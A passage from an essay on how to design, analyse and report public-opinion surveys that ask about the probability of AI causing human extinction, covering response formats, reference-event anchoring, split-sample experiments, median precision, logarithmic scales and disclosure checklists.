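The weight *w* is 1 for someone who is completely sure and 0 for someone with no idea. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible but has a *w* of 0.7 will answer 15%.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reaches a similar result by assuming that people estimate probabilities from memory and make random errors. Most errors raise the estimate for a very unlikely event because the estimate can't go much lower. If a person misreads a memory with probability *d*, her average estimate is (1 − 2*d*) × belief + *d*, the same formula with *w* = 1 − 2*d*. An error rate of 15% would turn a belief of zero into an average answer of 15%.

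This could explain why training lowered estimates in the study by Coleman and colleagues. If practice with probabilities made people surer of their answers, their estimates would have moved away from 50% even though they had learned nothing new about extinction. But the formula can't describe everyone with the same *w*. In 2018, 34% of respondents typed 0% for extinction within 50 years, an answer the formula doesn't allow when *w* is 0.7.

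An estimate can also be too high for reasons unrelated to how researchers asked the question. People overestimate the size of minority groups, and some researchers attribute this to uncertainty when answering surveys. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that this is only part of the explanation. They report experiments suggesting that people notice and remember rare things more, so minorities really do seem larger to them. Similarly, vivid stories about AI could lead someone to believe that extinction is likely, and her answer would be sincere even if that belief was wrong.

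Suppose, though, that the sceptic is right about the level. Comparisons may still be useful. In these invented examples, the answers follow the formula.

| Group | Belief | *w* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 0.7 | 16.4% |
| Group B | 10% | 0.7 | 22.0% |
| Group B, if it is more certain | 10% | 0.9 | 14.0% |
| Group A a year later, now more certain | 2% | 0.9 | 6.8% |

When both groups are equally uncertain, their answers are too high but in the right order. The gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 5.6, and a real change over time would look smaller by the same proportion. But if Group B is more certain than Group A, the order reverses. And if Group A becomes more certain, a pollster will report a fall from 16.4% to 6.8% although nobody's belief has changed.

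Some comparisons seem to hold even when the estimates themselves are far off. In the XPT's public survey, the median for AI stayed at about half the median for all causes when the format changed. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that the threat Americans perceived from AI rose between 2021 and 2023, and we can accept that it rose without knowing what probability anyone had in mind. We should be more cautious about differences between men and women, or between political parties, if one group is less certain than the other.

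### Who means what

A median of 15% can occur even if few people answered 15%, so no single interpretation can explain it. People who have studied the arguments about AI for years probably do have a belief to report. Eight of the ten self-described experts at Harvard chose the same range after the event as before it, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate between concerned and sceptical participants, the two sides hardly changed their views. Their beliefs can still be mistaken. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years, which range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

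Someone who answers 0% or 1% probably has a belief, but often holds it in words, such as "it won't happen", and chooses the closest number on the scale. This would explain how the same person can be very confident in that answer and still give a chance of one in a hundred million when another format allows it.

Many answers of 50% probably mean "I don't know", which *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) calls epistemic uncertainty. In 2018, 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. If they had meant it literally, we would expect a similar share to give a date within a century when asked how long humanity has left. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% did so, though with different participants.

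Answers between about 5% and 30% from people new to the subject are the most likely to be guesses. These people may have long thought that extinction from AI is unlikely but possible, and made up only the number. If so, they could answer 15% today and 5% next month without changing their minds about AI.

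## Designing and reporting a survey

A pollster asking about extinction from AI should first decide whether she needs a probability, a ranking or a trend. To get a probability, she has to ask for a number. To get a ranking, she can ask people to rate several dangers or compare them in pairs. To get a trend, she should repeat an old question word for word, even if it is badly written, because changing it would break the comparison. If she wants both a trend and a better question, she can give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. The half that gets the old version continues the series, and the difference between the halves shows how much the new wording changes the answers.

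### Writing the question

The question has to settle what counts as extinction, what counts as AI causing it, and by when. Karger said in his interview with Rodriguez that the XPT gave its forecasters about three pages on what "an AI-caused existential catastrophe" meant. Few people would read three pages in a ten-minute poll, so a short definition should deal with the cases that respondents are most likely to interpret differently. For example:

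> What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100? "Extinction" means that nobody is left alive. Include extinction caused by AI systems acting on their own or by people using AI as a weapon.

Among response scales, a box for typing a number gives respondents fewer cues than a list of options does. A slider's starting point can act as an anchor. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* used a slider that started in the centre. It acknowledged that this might pull answers towards the middle, but did not expect the effect to interfere with its analysis. The effect would be a bigger problem in a poll about extinction, where the level of the answers is the main result and the middle of the slider is 50%.

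Respondents who don't know the chance need a way to say so instead of answering 50%. The survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* told respondents before they began that 50% means an event is as likely as not, and that 0% means it will certainly never happen. A pollster can offer a "don't know" button along with an explanation like this, ask those who press it for their best guess, and publish the results with and without those guesses. The explanation may move some people from 0% to 1%, so every respondent should see the same text.

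Questions with known answers can test how well people handle small probabilities. Some test arithmetic. *A new adaptive testing algorithm for shortening health literacy assessments* describes a scale of eight questions about probabilities, two multiple-choice and six fill-in-the-blank. Others test knowledge of the world, such as the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, which Karger gave as about 1 in 50,000. Someone who answers 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500,000 is off by a factor of ten.

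If people who do well on these questions give very different estimates of the chance of extinction from people who do badly, the headline figure partly reflects skill with numbers. The pollster should still keep the poor scorers, because without them the sample would no longer represent the public. She should ask these questions after the one on extinction, since mentioning bee stings gives people something to compare extinction with.

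Before the survey, the researcher should interview a few people as they answer a draft, asking what they pictured and why they chose their number. Ten interviews will catch most common misunderstandings. If a fifth of people think 1 in 1,000 is a bigger risk than 1 in 10, the chance that none of ten interviewees makes this mistake is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%. With five interviewees, it is 33%.

Finally, the researcher should publicly register her rules for excluding people and handling zeros before collecting any data. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* registered its analysis plan in this way. For a survey about extinction, the rules also have to cover awkward cases. A person who types 2 after "1 in" may mean 2%, but has given a chance of one in two. The survey can ask whether they meant 50%, as long as it has already saved their first answer and the plan specifies which answer to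 publish.

### Six groups to separate format from examples

A split-sample experiment with six groups could show how much of the drop in the XPT's follow-up survey came from the one-in-X format and how much from the reference events. Half the respondents would answer in percentages and half in the one-in-X format. Within each half, a third would see no reference events, a third mostly common ones, and a third mostly rare ones. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* used a similar design with eight groups, which combined a high or low risk, percentages or frequencies, and an ordinary or logarithmic scale. People in that experiment judged a risk they had been shown, but the design separates the effects of each factor in the same way.

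The two lists of examples should be the same length and overlap a little. The common list could contain a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a die landing on five (1 in 6), drawing the ace of spades from a full pack (1 in 52) and dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). The rare list could keep the coin and lightning examples and add twenty heads in a row (about 1 in a million) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

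Respondents should see the examples in the format they will answer in, so those answering in percentages would read that the chance of dying from lightning is about 0.0003%. Both formats also need a box for "no chance at all", because otherwise only the percentage groups could answer zero, making the comparison unfair. Everyone should be new to the subject and answer only once, unlike the people in the XPT's follow-up.

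Each explanation of the original result predicts a different pattern. The medians in this table are invented, and all are shown as the X in "1 in X", including those from the percentage groups.

| What lowers the answers | Percentage, no examples | Percentage, common | Percentage, rare | One-in-X, no examples | One-in-X, common | One-in-X, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The format alone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
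| People answer near the typical example | 50 | 10 | 1 million | 50 | 10 | 1 million |
| People copy the lowest example | 50 | 300,000 | 10 million | 50 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| The format and rare examples, by a factor of 1,000 each | 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50 million |
| Rare examples, but only in the one-in-X format | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 million |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

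The last pattern would suggest that the XPT's respondents lowered their answers because the institute asked them twice, or because they differed from the new sample. Real results would probably mix several patterns. For instance, if a quarter of one group gave exactly 1 in 300,000 and a quarter of another gave exactly 1 in 10 million, copying would be part of the explanation even if the medians matched another row.

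The known-answer questions also help show whether rare examples teach people about small probabilities or just lower their answers. If people who saw the rare list also give more accurate estimates for bee stings, the examples taught them something. If they put bee stings at 1 in 5 million, the list has made them underestimate an ordinary risk by a factor of 100, and it may have made them underestimate the risk from AI too.

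### How precise a median is

Suppose 400 people in each group give an estimate, or 2,400 in total. In a random sample, each person has a 50% chance of answering below the population's median. The number in each group who do so averages 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so in 95% of samples it is between about 180 and 220. With the answers ranked from lowest to highest, the 95% interval for the median therefore runs roughly from the 180th answer to the 220th.

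The width of that interval depends on how the answers are spread. If the 180th is 1% and the 220th is 3%, the survey has measured the median fairly well. But if the answers fall into two clumps, the 180th might be 1 in a million and the 220th 1%, a range of four orders of magnitude. With 1,600 people, four times as many, the interval would run from about the 761st answer to the 839th. It would cover half as large a share of the answers, but its two ends could still lie in different clumps.

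The pollster should therefore also compare the share of each group that answers 1% or more. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points for each share and about 7 points for the difference between two groups.

Weighting widens all these intervals. With weights as uneven as those in YouGov's 2025 poll, a sample of 400 people would be about as precise as an unweighted sample of 230, and the interval for the median would run from roughly the 44th percentile to the 56th, instead of the 45th to the 55th.

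Opt-in panels raise a more basic problem, because the calculation assumes a random sample. *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), allows measures of precision for such samples only with a detailed account of the model behind them. Otherwise, the pollster should state that the sample was not random and give no margin of error. In the six-group experiment, however, people are assigned to groups at random, so an opt-in panel can provide good evidence that rare examples lower its members' answers, even if it can't show what the whole country thinks.

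### Why the results need a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is as long as the step from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million. An ordinary scale would hide most of what the experiment is meant to find. In the fourth row of the table, rare examples alone lower the median from 2% to 0.002%, a drop of 1.998 percentage points. Adding the one-in-X format lowers it to 1 in 50 million, a further drop of less than 0.002 points. On an ordinary scale, the format would seem to have almost no effect, though each change lowers the median by a factor of 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the two drops are the same size.

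Whether two groups appear to agree can also depend on the choice of scale. Karger told Rodriguez that AI experts began the XPT with a median of 6% for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters with a median of 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. In percentage points, the gap shrank by more than half, from 5.5 to 2.6. But the experts' median was about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times, so on a logarithmic scale the gap shrank by only about a sixth.

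A logarithmic scale has no zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it. The simplest rule is to rank zeros below every other answer, which is enough to find the median, and to show their share in a separate bar beside the chart. If more than half of a group answers zero, the median is zero and the change can't be expressed as a ratio, so the analyst has to compare shares instead. If a calculation needs a number in place of zero, the analyst should choose one in advance and repeat the calculation with a much smaller one.

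### Asking "more or less likely than X?"

A survey can also avoid numbers by asking people whether they think extinction from AI is more or less likely than some other event, such as being struck by lightning. Morris suggests this approach in setting out the Forecasting Research Institute's plans after the XPT. Researchers who study the senses use similar comparisons to measure how loud or bright something seems.

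A few such questions can narrow down an estimate quickly. Suppose a pollster has seven comparison events, with chances from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, each ten times less likely than the one before. The pollster first asks whether extinction is more likely than the middle event, at 1 in 10,000. If the respondent says yes, the next comparison is with the event at 1 in 100, and otherwise with the one at 1 in a million. Three answers place the respondent's estimate in one of eight ranges, and the respondent never has to think of a number.

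*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) suggests that comparisons are also often less sensitive than numerical estimates to random fluctuations in a person's judgement. Someone whose estimate drifts between 1% and 5% from day to day will consistently rate extinction as more likely than her own death by lightning.

But according to the same work, people's comparisons routinely break even basic rules of probability. A respondent might, for example, rate "AI escapes human control and kills everyone" as more likely than "AI kills everyone". Checking for all such contradictions takes many questions. Five causes of extinction can be combined in 32 ways, from none to all five, which makes 496 pairs to compare.

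Comparisons also work only if people know how likely the other event is. Rodriguez's first guess for bee stings was too low by a factor of at least 20, so if she had rated extinction as slightly more likely than a fatal sting, a pollster would have recorded a higher estimate than she meant. Even a familiar event can be ambiguous. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* gives the chance of being struck by lightning in the United States as less than 1 in a million, while the XPT's follow-up put the chance of dying from it at 1 in 300,000. The first figure is presumably for one year and the second is for a lifetime. A respondent may also call death by lightning more likely than extinction because lightning kills somebody every year, even though the comparison is with her own chance of dying from it.

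*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* also warns that comparisons with unrelated risks may not help people perceive a risk accurately, and considers comparisons within the same kind of risk more promising. A pollster could ask whether AI is more likely than a pandemic to cause extinction. That would be easier to think about than a comparison with lightning, but nobody knows the chance of extinction from a pandemic, so the answers would rank the two risks without giving a probability for AI.

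The six-group experiment could add a seventh group that answers comparative questions. If the pollster chose each person's first comparison at random, she could also check whether people who start with a rare event end up with lower estimates.

### Ideas from forecasting research

In their 2022 proposals for better judgments of existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest methods for forecasting tournaments, some of which a public survey could also use. One method reverses the usual question: the researcher names a probability, and the forecaster gives the outcome that matches it, such as the number of deaths from AI that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. Forecasters then don't see a list of outcome ranges, which might suggest an answer. But the researcher still chooses the probabilities, and people who see 1% and 0.1% may take them as a hint about which chances are reasonable.

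Another proposal is the *conditional tree*, which divides a distant event into branches according to what happens sooner. A good branching question should change forecasters' estimates of the final outcome while reducing disagreement within each branch. Karger and colleagues measure this with an *evidence ratio*, the difference between the average estimates on the two branches divided by the average standard deviation within them. (A small constant is added to the denominator.)

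Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average if AI masters a set of programming tasks by 2030, and at 2% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 5 and 3 percentage points. Dividing the difference between the averages (8 points) by the average standard deviation (4 points) gives a ratio of 2. For a useless question, such as whether the Red Sox win the World Series, the ratio would be close to zero. A survey could use just one such condition, asking for the chance that very capable AI arrives by some date, the chance of extinction if it does, and the chance of extinction if it doesn't. The overall chance implied by those three answers should match the respondent's direct estimate. If it doesn't, the pollster should publish both.

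Karger and colleagues also want forecasters to practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answers. They would score forecasts with a logarithmic rule, ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The more common Brier rule, 2(1 − *f*)², gives nearly the same score to very different small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 1.96 and one who gave it 0.001% gets 2.00 (the worst possible score is 2). Under the logarithmic rule, they get −4.6 and −11.5, and a forecaster who gave it zero gets minus infinity.

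These methods suit selected forecasters with plenty of time better than people filling in a poll. Karger and colleagues describe their estimates of the benefits as guesswork. In a survey, people who have practised with small probabilities no longer represent the general public. Training a random half of the sample would solve this, since the other half would still show how untrained people answer.

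Karger and colleagues argue that if policymakers ignore risks below some threshold, such as 1%, researchers should educate them rather than distort the forecasts. This warning applies to any survey: a pollster would be making the same mistake by choosing the percentage format because it produces figures that politicians will notice, or by choosing examples of rare events to make the public look calm.

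### What to publish

AAPOR's rules require disclosure of most of what readers need, including who paid for the survey, the exact wording, and anything beforehand that might have influenced the answers. They do not require the full distribution of answers, which matters a great deal for this subject. The checklist adds that distribution and the results for each format.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
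| Exact wording | The full question, with its definitions, deadline and any conditions |
| What came before | Earlier questions, introductions and reference events, in order |
| Answer options | The format, any list or slider with its starting point, and whether people could answer zero or "don't know" |
| Sample | Who paid for and ran the survey, the dates, the population, how people were recruited and rewarded, and how many answered |
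| Exclusions and weighting | The rules, when the pollster fixed them, how many people they removed, and the variables used for weighting |
| Full distribution | The shares answering 0%, 50%, 100% and "don't know", the share in each order of magnitude, and the median and mean |
| Results by format | Separate figures for every version of the question, including versions that gave unwelcome results |
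| Precision | An interval for the median, or a statement that the sample doesn't support one |
| Use of AI | Any AI used to produce, clean or code the answers, and how people checked its work |

AAPOR requires pollsters to make clear when some "respondents" are not human. This matters because bots in an opt-in panel could make the public seem to agree on a moderate figure that few people had given. Kauk found that language models typically answer about 10% when asked about extinction or disempowerment, and that their answers vary much less than people's do.

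Publishing the individual answers, with identifying details removed, lets other researchers try different rules. Weldon describes how the Roper Center, the world's largest archive of public opinion surveys, decided to raise its minimum disclosure requirements and to score new submissions for transparency.

A news report has no room for the whole checklist, but one sentence can hold the essentials. For the Rethink Priorities survey of June 2023, it might read:

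In June 2023, an online survey asked 2,407 US adults from an opt-in panel for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% after adjustment to match the adult population. Another survey, which used a different format and showed people examples of rare events, produced a far lower figure.
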